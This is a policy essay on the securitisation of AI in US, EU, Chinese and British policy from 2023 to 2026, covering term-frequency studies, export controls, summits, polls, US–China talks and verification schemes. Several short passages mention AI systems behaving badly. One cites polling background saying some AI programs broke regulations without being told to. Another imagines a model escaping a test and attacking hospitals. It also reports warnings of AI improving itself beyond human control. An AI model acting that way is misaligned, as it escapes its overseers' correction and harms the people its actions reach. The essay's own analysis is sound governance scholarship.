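Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied the theory to 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific organisations, independent experts and the press. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", then recorded how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. This let them distinguish threat-based language, which names an enemy and calls for urgent, exceptional action, from risk-based language, which describes possible future harm from many causes and recommends precautions and regulation.

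Government bodies differed sharply in emphasis. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "militarization" made up 10.67% of all codings and "regulation" 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "militarization" made up 1.60% and "regulation" 20.32%. The commission's report also mentioned China 696 times. Scientists more often described a danger to all humanity, which the theory calls macrosecuritisation. Two of the texts contained no security language of either kind.

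These percentages partly reflect each document's purpose. A president writing to regulators will mention regulation, and a commission on national security will mention the armed forces. "Militarization" reached 43.7% in a Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security, although the service writes to inform Congress rather than alarm it. The researchers also chose government documents that already discussed AI in connection with security, risk or threats, so their study can't show how common such language is across government.

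Other studies found different concerns in official language. *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Automation* examined 44 academic, policy and media documents from 2019 to 2025 and found three main patterns, one of which was to present AI as an opportunity for human development and economic growth. *Trust in artificial intelligence* argues that American, Chinese and EU policies also appeal to emotion and offer people a stable sense of who they are as well as physical safety.

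### "Safety" in American, European and Chinese policy

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the United States, the European Union and China between 2023 and 2025. They moved a window of 15 words through each text and recorded which terms fell inside it together. They then scored each pair of terms with a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

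NPMI = ln[p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y))] ÷ −ln p(x,y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows containing term x, and p(x,y) is the share containing both terms. The score is 0 if two terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they only appear together.

| Texts | Term most closely tied to "safety" | NPMI | Windows with that term | Of those, windows that also contain "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
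| European Union | health | 0.52 | 975 | 715 |
| United States | robustness | 0.38 | 15 | 14 |
| China | stability | 0.24 | 135 | 128 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same word for different things. The EU treats AI as a product that needs certification, the United States as a system that should work reliably, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order.

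The American result is much weaker than it looks. A window that moves forward one word at a time covers each word 15 times, so a term found in 15 windows probably occurs only once in all the American texts. The second-closest term, "reliability", also appears in 15 windows. The European result rests on at least 65 uses of "health", but "health and safety" is a stock phrase in EU law. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", so the language itself links the two ideas.

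The Chinese and European findings fit their governments' rules. Many of the most influential terms in the Chinese texts concern generated content and its labelling, while the EU texts focus on formal assessments and the bodies that carry them out. The comparison is a poor guide to current American policy language because the American texts included Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

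### From warnings about a race to official policy

In a 2017 plan, quoted by Yang in *Transnational AI Ethics*, the Chinese government wrote that AI had become "a new focus of international competition". The next year Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, warned that talk of an AI race could do harm even if no race existed, because leaders afraid of losing might neglect safety and refuse to cooperate. In 2021 the political scientist Jinghan Zeng argued that China's central government was presenting AI as a security matter largely to win domestic support for its plans from local officials, companies and the public.

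Experts in the United States and China still described some of the same dangers in 2024, such as AI systems that copy or modify themselves, according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024).

The American government then adopted the language that Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh had warned about. In a January 2025 order, Trump made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). National security was one of three reasons, along with economic competitiveness and human flourishing. Later that year, Trump declared that the country was in "a race for global technology dominance" in his order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI (text reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*).

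Chinese documents for foreign readers sound more cooperative. Davutoğlu's *US assertiveness, China’s globalism, and the emerging AI governance race* reports that the Trump administration published a plan based on deregulation and technological supremacy in July 2025, and that China presented its own days later as a call for international cooperation. A government trying to win over other countries would probably use such words whatever its real plans, so the wording is weak evidence that Chinese leaders feel less competitive.

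### The four elements in 2026

On 21 May 2026 Trump refused to sign an early version of an executive order on testing frontier models. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026). Twelve days later he signed the revised order as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). In it, the administration promises to enhance "both our national security and our global AI dominance".

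Trying to protect these two things can lead to opposite policies. The government has a reason to test new models before anyone else gets them if computer networks are in danger, but the same test is a harmful delay if the danger is that China will catch up. In May, Trump used a security argument against government review.

In Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's terms, the order's language is mostly risk-based. Trump uses the word "threats" twice and "adversaries" once, and never mentions China. Most of the text concerns flaws, patches and access to defensive tools. The order also rules out compulsory licences for new models, so Trump treated AI as a security matter without taking the exceptional measure that the Copenhagen School would expect.

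The exceptional measure, export controls on Anthropic's two models, came ten days later. The way it was imposed fits the Paris School better. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used a type of letter that his department sent routinely, and nobody prepared the public for it. Sacks did not call the problem a "cyber weapon" until the next day. Security experts and members of Congress objected, but Lutnick did not need an audience to agree with the letter as long as Anthropic obeyed it.

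European lawmakers then described the controls themselves as a threat, warning of an American "kill switch". In July Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, sent US diplomats around the world talking points against the idea, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*. He also told them to discourage "so-called 'digital sovereignty'" projects, The Next Web (2026) reported. The International Association of Privacy Professionals instead called the episode a governance problem, an attempt at desecuritisation.

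### Companies as securitising actors

The Copenhagen School expected political leaders to make most securitising moves, but with AI, companies have often made them first. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety that ranked extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". On 23 September 2026 technology executives urged the UN Security Council to rein in AI, according to ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026).

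Anthropic went further in April 2026, when it withheld Mythos Preview from the general public. In doing so, the company announced both a threat and an exceptional measure to address it. In June, however, it played down the jailbreak of Fable 5. The two positions are consistent, because the first concerned a model's full ability and the second concerned a narrow way around a model's safeguards. But a company that has warned people about its models will find it harder to reassure officials later.

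Companies can profit from such warnings, because calling a model dangerous also advertises how capable it is. A warning is more credible if the company gives up sales to act on it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But the publicity may still have brought Anthropic other customers, including the government.

Governments also take up the companies' complaints, such as Anthropic's about distillation. In April 2026 the State Department told its diplomats to warn other countries about Chinese models distilled from American ones, and DeepSeek was among the companies it accused, according to GMA News' *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts*. American AI companies had a commercial interest in that warning. A company can restrict only its own products, so it has to persuade a government to restrict a competitor's.

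### The order to say "super intelligence"

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake" and that US government documents would use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". ABC News reported that shortly afterwards, an official in the State Department's bureau for international organisations emailed staff, telling them to replace the old term in all documents and positions and to use "SI" from then on.

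An executive order on 29 September extended the change to the whole federal government, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order covers official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). An October cable applied the change throughout the State Department, in emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but left legal language and historical records alone (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*).

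Trump was promoting the technology, which he called "amazing". He named no threat and asked for no exceptional measure, so this was not a securitising move.

The new term may still confuse discussions of security. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability, and many of the gravest warnings concern only AI of that kind. American diplomats must now use almost the same word for software as ordinary as a translation app. If another government proposed a ban on superintelligence, the two sides would first have to establish whether they were discussing a future danger or software already in use.

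The change also makes word counts a poor measure of officials' opinions about AI. "Super intelligence" will appear far more often in American documents after September 2026, even if those opinions have not changed.

### Whether audiences accept the security argument

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group founded by Eric Schmidt, surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. Nearly nine in ten thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. Yet 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development, and only 9% put speed first.

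Later polls also found strong support for government control. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's *New Polling* reports that 81% of voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred "guardrails" on AI, while 6% favoured no regulation. The institute campaigns for such rules, and almost anyone mildly worried about AI could choose guardrails over no regulation. In a July 2026 survey, voters in political battlegrounds strongly supported two more specific policies, a new federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*. An agency with a compulsory test would go well beyond the voluntary scheme Trump signed in June.

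People may want control of AI for reasons unrelated to national security. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in March 2026, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and more saw harm than good in its effect on their daily lives. Someone who fears losing a job can give the same answer to a question about regulation as someone who fears Chinese hackers.

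Wording can also raise support. Before asking for people's views, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) gave them background information, including that some AI programs had "violated regulations, though they were not instructed to do so". That is a fair way to find out what informed citizens might want, but it does not measure what the public already thinks.

Americans are more divided about working with other countries. Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI or act independently. About six in ten Democrats preferred coordination, six in ten Republicans preferred acting alone, and independents split evenly. Coordination is a much weaker commitment than a treaty, so a voter could support regular meetings with China but still object to Chinese inspectors in an American data centre.

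Even before the June export controls, people abroad trusted the United States less than the EU to regulate AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, a median of 53% trusted the EU to do so, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China.

AI experts are far more optimistic about AI than the public, but about as supportive of regulation. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in the second half of 2024 and published the results in April 2025. It found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But 56% of the experts and 58% of the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. In a smaller survey, published in early 2025, 78% of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

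The evidence that experts want international rules comes mainly from open statements. Scientists from China and Western countries have signed several since 2023 through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The signatories include some of the field's most respected researchers, but people who disagree don't sign, so the statements don't measure the share of experts who would support a treaty.

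None of these surveys measured the views of Anthropic, the courts or Congress, the audience that mattered most to the Commerce Department in June. Voters learned of the licence requirement only after it had taken effect. Critics of the Copenhagen School have long complained that it doesn't specify which audience counts or how much agreement is enough.

### Whether the language caused the policies

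Talk of a race does not by itself explain the events of 2026, because Chinese and American officials had talked that way for years before June, when the US government first stopped people from using a released model. The models' abilities had changed much more recently. Mythos Preview appeared in April, and both June orders and the export controls followed within ten weeks. That timing suggests officials were reacting at least partly to what the models could do.

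Language may have influenced the form of the reaction. Lutnick's letter restricted foreigners, which fits a story about foreign enemies, although an American criminal could have misused the same jailbreak. A simpler explanation is that export-control law was the quickest power available, and it works by restricting foreigners. A comparison with Britain doesn't settle the question. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the same models and the country imposed no such control, but it had no comparable company to restrict.

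Repeated surveys can help show when opinion changed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put many of the same questions to about 1,300 American adults in February and March and again in June and July. Comparing the results can show whether opinion changed but not why, because Mythos Preview, the two June orders and the export controls all came between the start of the first survey and the end of the second.

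Internal documents, like those Judge Lin examined in the California lawsuit, are better evidence of why officials acted. No one has published similar documents on the export controls.

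## Whether securitisation helps or harms international agreement

Governments rarely explain fully why they treat AI as a security matter, but they publish much of what they agree with each other. Those agreements offer a partial test of whether security language helps or harms diplomacy.

Supporters of a security approach expect it to produce more and better agreements, because it brings money, trained inspectors, protection against theft and the attention of presidents. If they are right, rival governments should agree in most detail on the uses of AI they consider most dangerous, and set up ways to check that each side keeps its promises. If leaders took charge of the subject and produced only vague statements, that would be evidence against this view.

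Critics expect security language to turn a shared danger into a contest for advantage. They also say it hides information that agreements need, shuts out smaller countries and civil society, and speeds up races. If they are right, rivals should meet less often or agree on less as they tighten controls.

### Who makes each argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known cases for a security approach in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wanted the US government to run the most advanced AI project, protect it from Chinese spies and offer China a deal once the American lead was clear. The US would have less bargaining power if spies had already stolen the technology. Supporters can also point out that military and intelligence officials helped negotiate Cold War arms agreements, and that spy satellites monitored compliance. *Governing dual-use technologies*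 (2024) studies past security agreements for lessons about AI.

Security can also be a reason to cooperate. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026) argues that powerful models are becoming available to groups without much infrastructure, which creates dangers that cross borders. China and the United States both want to prevent criminal gangs from shutting down their hospitals, even if each would like to be able to shut down the other's power grid.

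*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues the opposite. When officials equate leading in AI with national security, they create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". They then treat how long to test a new model, a question with several reasonable answers, as a matter of national survival. ORF Middle East's *AI safety on the chopping block* finds that competition between Washington and Beijing has already reduced the room for joint work.

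Some critics care most about who makes decisions about AI. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, call for democratic debate about how much harm from AI people should accept. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* accuses AI companies of warning about China to attract helpful regulation and avoid unwelcome regulation. That is a good reason to check the companies' claims, but a warning that benefits a company may still be true.

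*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) responds to Aschenbrenner's plan by arguing that China might attack before the American lead was secure, so both countries would do better to hold back. Aschenbrenner doubted that such restraint would last, because the first country to abandon it could pull far ahead within months. Both arguments rest on the disputed assumption that a short lead could be decisive.

The political scientist Nathan Sears offered a way to reconcile the two positions. He distinguished between protecting a nation and protecting humanity, and studied why states so often fail to act against dangers to everyone. His dissertation found that success or failure depended mainly on whether the great powers agreed or were rivals, according to the abstract in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. On this view, security language can help if the great powers accept that they face the same threat. Their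 agreement is difficult to measure beforehand, but without such a measure, the only evidence that they agreed is a treaty's success. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) responded to Sears's earlier work by asking whether a policy of protecting humanity would safeguard it or globalise power.

### The record since 2023

| Process | Security framing | Result | Who stayed out | Can outsiders check compliance? |
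|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | Strong, about a danger to everyone | Joint declaration on risks | China, from a separate plan for testing | No specific duties to check |
| Seoul summit, 2024 | Strong | Safety promises by 16 companies | China did not sign the governments' statements | Partly, because companies promised to publish plans |
| Paris summit, 2025 | Weak | Principles for inclusive and sustainable AI | United States and Britain | No |
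| New Delhi summit, 2026 | Weak | Voluntary cooperation on access and benefits | No leading AI power | No |
| US–China nuclear statement, 2024 | Very strong | Humans to control decisions to use nuclear weapons | All other nuclear powers | No |
| US–China talks, 2026 | Strong | Regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | All other countries | Hardly |
| UN panel and dialogue | Military matters excluded | Scientific reports and discussion | United States opposed the panel's appointment | No duties to check |
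| Summits on military AI | Very strong | Voluntary principles | United States and China, in 2026 | No |
| UN cyber talks | Very strong | Eleven voluntary norms and a permanent forum | Almost nobody | Only by investigating attacks |

### Four AI summits

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The next day a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, backed safety tests of new models before release. China came to the summit because the danger was described as common to all, but it took no part in the practical work on national security.

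At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including one from China, promised that before the next summit they would publish plans for managing severe risks. Outsiders could check whether they did, and several companies missed the deadline. The promise did not require them to let inspectors see their models.

The Paris summit of February 2025 gave much less attention to security. Lawfare describes a wider turn from risks to benefits in that period and attributes it to the Trump administration's influence, geopolitical competition, industry pressure and AI's successes. About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's statement, but playing down security did not bring everyone together. The United States refused to sign, and Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation. Britain also refused, partly because it thought the text did not deal adequately with national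 security.

In February 2026 more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that contained only voluntary measures. The number of signatories had nearly tripled since Bletchley as the subject moved away from security. This fits the critics' claim that security talk excludes smaller countries, but the later hosts also invited more governments, and almost any government can sign a text that imposes no obligations.

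### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the Chinese side used them to complain about American technology restrictions. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two weeks later the United States tightened its chip controls again. The nuclear statement supports the view that rivals can agree when the danger is extreme. It also required little of either government, since neither was known to want AI to make that decision and neither can inspect the other's nuclear command system to verify compliance.

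The US and Chinese governments held no second round of AI talks before Biden left office. In May 2026 Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing and agreed to start talks between their governments. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first AI dialogue between the two countries under Trump. A panel of specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* was unsure how promising the new channels were. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more hopeful and thought the meeting had put AI into a more pragmatic framework.

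Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the dialogue took place shortly before Xi's late-September visit to Washington, while Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails. The visit produced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and an agreement to set up a channel for incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) said the summit brought no major breakthrough but its working groups might stop disputes from escalating.

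*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the fact sheet does not define an incident. Before the summit, American negotiators had proposed an alert system for incidents that count as national security threats. That definition would leave out many incidents. If a Chinese company's model escaped from a test and attacked hospitals in Brazil, American engineers would want to know how it got out, but Chinese officials could decide that it threatened neither country's national security and say nothing. A channel is also useful only if somebody answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

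China's account of the September talks put more weight on joint action. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. On the American side, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and still disagreed in public. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters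 story, quotes two versions of this, one saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and the other applying the rule to a "major military operation".

The difference matters for cyber operations. An AI agent that breaks into a ministry's mail server makes thousands of decisions, but no general would call the break-in a major operation. The first version would require a person to take part in every one of those decisions, while the second might not apply at all.

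Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The two governments kept meeting and reached new understandings while the controls got tighter, which counts against the critics' view that securitisation harms agreement. The supporters' view that it helps gets little more support, because the results after three summits in 2026 were a dialogue, an undefined channel and a principle that nobody can check.

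Chinese commentators saw the talks as part of the competition. According to Asia Times (2026), they said Washington had asked for the dialogue because it feared China was gaining the advantage, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They also expected further American restrictions to make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. If officials in Beijing think the same way, they may treat an American safety proposal as an attempt to slow China down.

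### Chinese reaction to the NSA plan

The NSA's plan for separate centres on China and AI became public on 13 September, eleven days before Trump and Xi met at the White House. In Global Times' *NSA’s reported restructuring with China-focused organization signals shift toward ‘systemic competition’* (2026), Shen Yi of Fudan University warned that expanding American espionage would erode trust and make Washington's talk of stable relations seem insincere. He added that the plan was not evidence that any particular attack had begun.

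The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state and was commenting on a rival's spies, so its alarm is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately thought. The plan did not stop them from agreeing to the incident channel. It may have made them agree to less, but there is no public record of what they would otherwise have offered. Chinese-linked hackers were also using AI against American targets that autumn, so any loss of trust had causes on both sides.

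Shen's own account helps explain why talks survive. He sees a "persistent dual logic" in American policy. Washington knows that a miscalculation over AI or in cyberspace could be very damaging, so it needs to communicate, but it also wants to use its advantages to put pressure on China. The reorganisation could do more harm once the channel is working. If American officials warned that a Chinese model was attacking power companies and the evidence came from the NSA, Chinese officials would have to ask how the NSA got it.

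### The UN's panel and its dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military matters. It adopted the resolution without a vote. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members the following February, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

The American government objects to global governance of AI in general, so leaving military matters out of the panel's work did not satisfy it. The exclusion also means that the experts can report on how well models find software flaws, but not on how armies use the models.

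The UN process includes the countries that US–China talks leave out. The Bennett School (2026) objected in July that Western governments fixated on a two-country race were overlooking the rules that most of the world was already developing. Its analysis of 1,041 policy documents from nine major international bodies is good evidence that other countries are active, but they cannot limit the strongest models unless the United States and China, where companies build most of them, cooperate.

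### Talks on military AI and cyberspace

Support for international statements on military AI has fallen since 2023, even though the supporters' claim should hold best there, because everyone involved already regards military AI as a security matter. At a summit in The Hague in 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible use. China did not endorse the document from the next summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not. Armed forces may be less willing to accept limits now that AI is more useful to them, though relations between the United States and its allies had also deteriorated by 2026.

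UN talks on cyberspace have produced more. In 2015 a group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms, and the General Assembly then called on all states to follow them. One is that a state should not knowingly damage another's critical infrastructure. Five months after the experts agreed, hackers whom Western governments link to Russia's military intelligence service cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine. The talks continued anyway, and in July 2025 UN members agreed to set up a permanent forum.

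The UN has no inspectors for these norms, but private companies can sometimes see whether states change their behaviour. In September 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal business secrets by hacking. The security firm FireEye later reported a sharp fall in Chinese intrusions, but the fall had begun in 2014, before the promise. American indictments and threats of sanctions may have contributed as much as the agreement did.

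The law professor Ashley Deeks predicted in *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation* (2023) that national security AI would follow the path of cyber operations. She thought small groups of states and individual governments would develop shared expectations, and that a regime like nuclear arms control was far less likely. The record since then fits her prediction quite well. However, informal expectations are a poor substitute for a treaty if one hidden violation could do enormous damage.

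### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed that the group agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

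- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Governments could check compliance with the second and third fairly easily, by counting late reports or asking whether the experts got access. The first is much harder to check. Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The fourth depends on who counts as a bad actor, and the American and Chinese governments would probably disagree about that.

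Burnham used both kinds of security argument. He cited the risk of losing control of AI, which would endanger everyone, and a recent attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, a national problem that he thought AI tools had enabled. The government had also just budgeted £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This supports the claim that security concerns bring money, though the money is for Britain's own defence, not an international inspectorate.

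The biggest obstacle is participation. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that the plan needs both the United States and China, and the American government has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker in September. Chinese officials may doubt this, because Britain belongs to the Five Eyes and its AI Security Institute tests Chinese models jointly with the Americans. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will put international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament.

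Apparent agreement on "human control" may also hide differences. Burnham mainly means being able to stop an AI system that improves itself, while Bessent means having a person involved in military action. Guo and Zhang found the same pattern in official uses of "safety". British negotiators could test for such differences by asking each government which systems it would have to change to comply with the principle.

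### Allies after the June controls

The June export controls gave allies reason both to want international rules and to rely less on the United States. Marco Rubio's instructions to diplomats suggest that American officials took European warnings of a "kill switch" seriously.

An ally that has to build its own models becomes another competitor, which would make a later agreement harder to negotiate. But an ally with its own testing institute could check American claims about a dangerous model and would have something to offer in exchange for access. Burnham has offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise, which might help some of them gain that ability for much less than it would cost to build a frontier model. So far the public evidence is mostly speeches and plans. Better evidence would be an allied government refusing to join an American-led agreement and citing the June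 controls.

### Strategy exercises

Because real cases are so few, researchers also use games. In *Intelligence Rising*, players act as governments and AI companies and decide what to build, what to share and whom to trust. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues published lessons from 43 of these games. Players often made international agreements, but these were often fragile, and races destabilised the simulated world. *The Manhattan Trap* reports that countries falling behind regularly went to war.

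These results support the critics' fear of racing, but the game did not separately test the effect of security language. The people who ran the games wrote the published lessons and also chose the rules, including how powerful AI could become. Players may also be more willing to fight than real leaders, because nobody dies in a game.

A better test would give every team the same technology but vary the briefing, so that half the teams read about a threat from a rival country and half about a danger to everyone. The researchers would then count the agreements. They would need many games, because if 12 of 20 teams signed an agreement after one briefing and 8 of 20 after the other, the difference could easily be due to chance.

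### A common cause

More capable models frighten governments into imposing controls and also give them more to negotiate about. Controls and meetings would therefore increase together even if each new control made the meetings less productive. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, Trump and Xi discussed AI in May, the controls followed in June, and the formal dialogue followed in September. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) attributes the administration's more cautious policy partly to the new models' capabilities and partly to its dispute with Anthropic.

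One way around this problem is to look for a time when the language changed much faster than the technology, and January 2025 comes close. The United States had signed the Bletchley declaration and helped to lead the work at Seoul, but within weeks of Trump's inauguration it was talking about dominance and refused to sign the statement in Paris. The models had changed much less. However, Trump also disliked regulation and international institutions, so he might have refused even if he had never thought of AI as a security matter. The release of DeepSeek's R1 model on the day he took office further complicates the comparison.

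The public record could also understate what a security approach achieves. Officials may have agreed on more than they announced, particularly about cyber operations, and security talks are the most likely to stay secret.

### Reporting incidents without giving away secrets

Several proposals try to keep the attention and money that come from treating AI as a security issue while limiting the secrecy and suspicion. The cheapest is a shared system for reporting incidents. *Physical AI* (2026), which is about AI in robots and other machines, suggests judging any such system by whether investigators can follow an incident across borders without losing track of who was responsible or exposing sensitive information unnecessarily.

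Aviation shows how this can work. When an airliner crashes abroad, investigators from the country that built it can join the inquiry, whose purpose is to prevent another crash, not to assign blame. A report on an AI incident could describe what the model did, whether it was still happening and how others could protect themselves, while leaving out the model's weights and the victim's name. The US–China channel could carry urgent warnings, with fuller reports going to a wider group later. Governments would probably still hide incidents caused by their own intelligence agencies, so the system would work best for accidents and crime.

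### Checking a training run

Inspectors could also check how a company trained a model without seeing the model. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed roughly the following method. During training, the company's chips regularly record a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights. The company keeps the weights and a log of the training. Later an inspector picks a few stretches of the log at random, and a computer that both sides trust repeats those parts of the training. If the new fingerprints don't match the recorded ones, the log is false.

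Random checks can be efficient. If a company falsified a share f of the stretches and the inspector checked n of them, the chance of finding at least one false stretch would be about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the log were falsified, 60 checks would give a 95% chance of finding a false stretch. But the method can't detect a training run in a data centre the inspectors don't know about, and it depends on chips that the owner can't tamper with.

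*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) identifies verification methods as one of the more suitable areas for cooperation. It also lists the dangers rivals see in joint research, which could advance AI everywhere, help one side more than the other, expose secrets or give a hostile participant a chance to do harm. Two governments could build and attack a fingerprinting system together using an old open-weight model, so neither would have to reveal its best model.

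The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent for inspecting private companies. Its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants. During a surprise inspection, the host can cover sensitive equipment or turn off a computer screen, as long as it finds another way to answer the inspectors' concern. No member has ever requested a surprise inspection, so the most intrusive part of the system is untested.

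### Joint laboratories and civilian institutes

A much more ambitious idea is a joint laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics centre. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers whether rival countries could run one together, with each able to withhold money if it doubted the project's safety or security. The laboratory would need extremely strong protection against theft, and in the worst case it could put the technology under the control of one oppressive government. American officials seem very unlikely to share something more powerful than Mythos 5 with China after a year in which the United States would not let allied customers use that model without a licence.

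Some civilian institutes already work alongside intelligence agencies. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes many of its results, and GCHQ can supply knowledge of real attackers that no civilian laboratory has. This arrangement can give foreign governments evidence they can examine, so that they need not take a spy agency's word. But *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), warns that Britain's reliance on technical experts and industry partners can narrow public debate about what AI is for, including its use in drones and targeting.

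Such an institute would need clear rules about what it passes on. If a foreign company's unreleased model found a serious software flaw during a test and the institute told only GCHQ, foreign companies would probably stop sending it models. The institute could promise to report every such flaw to the software's maker within, for example, seven days, and let an outside auditor publish how often it kept the promise. A Chinese developer's willingness to submit a model before release would then be a fair measure of rivals' trust in the arrangement.
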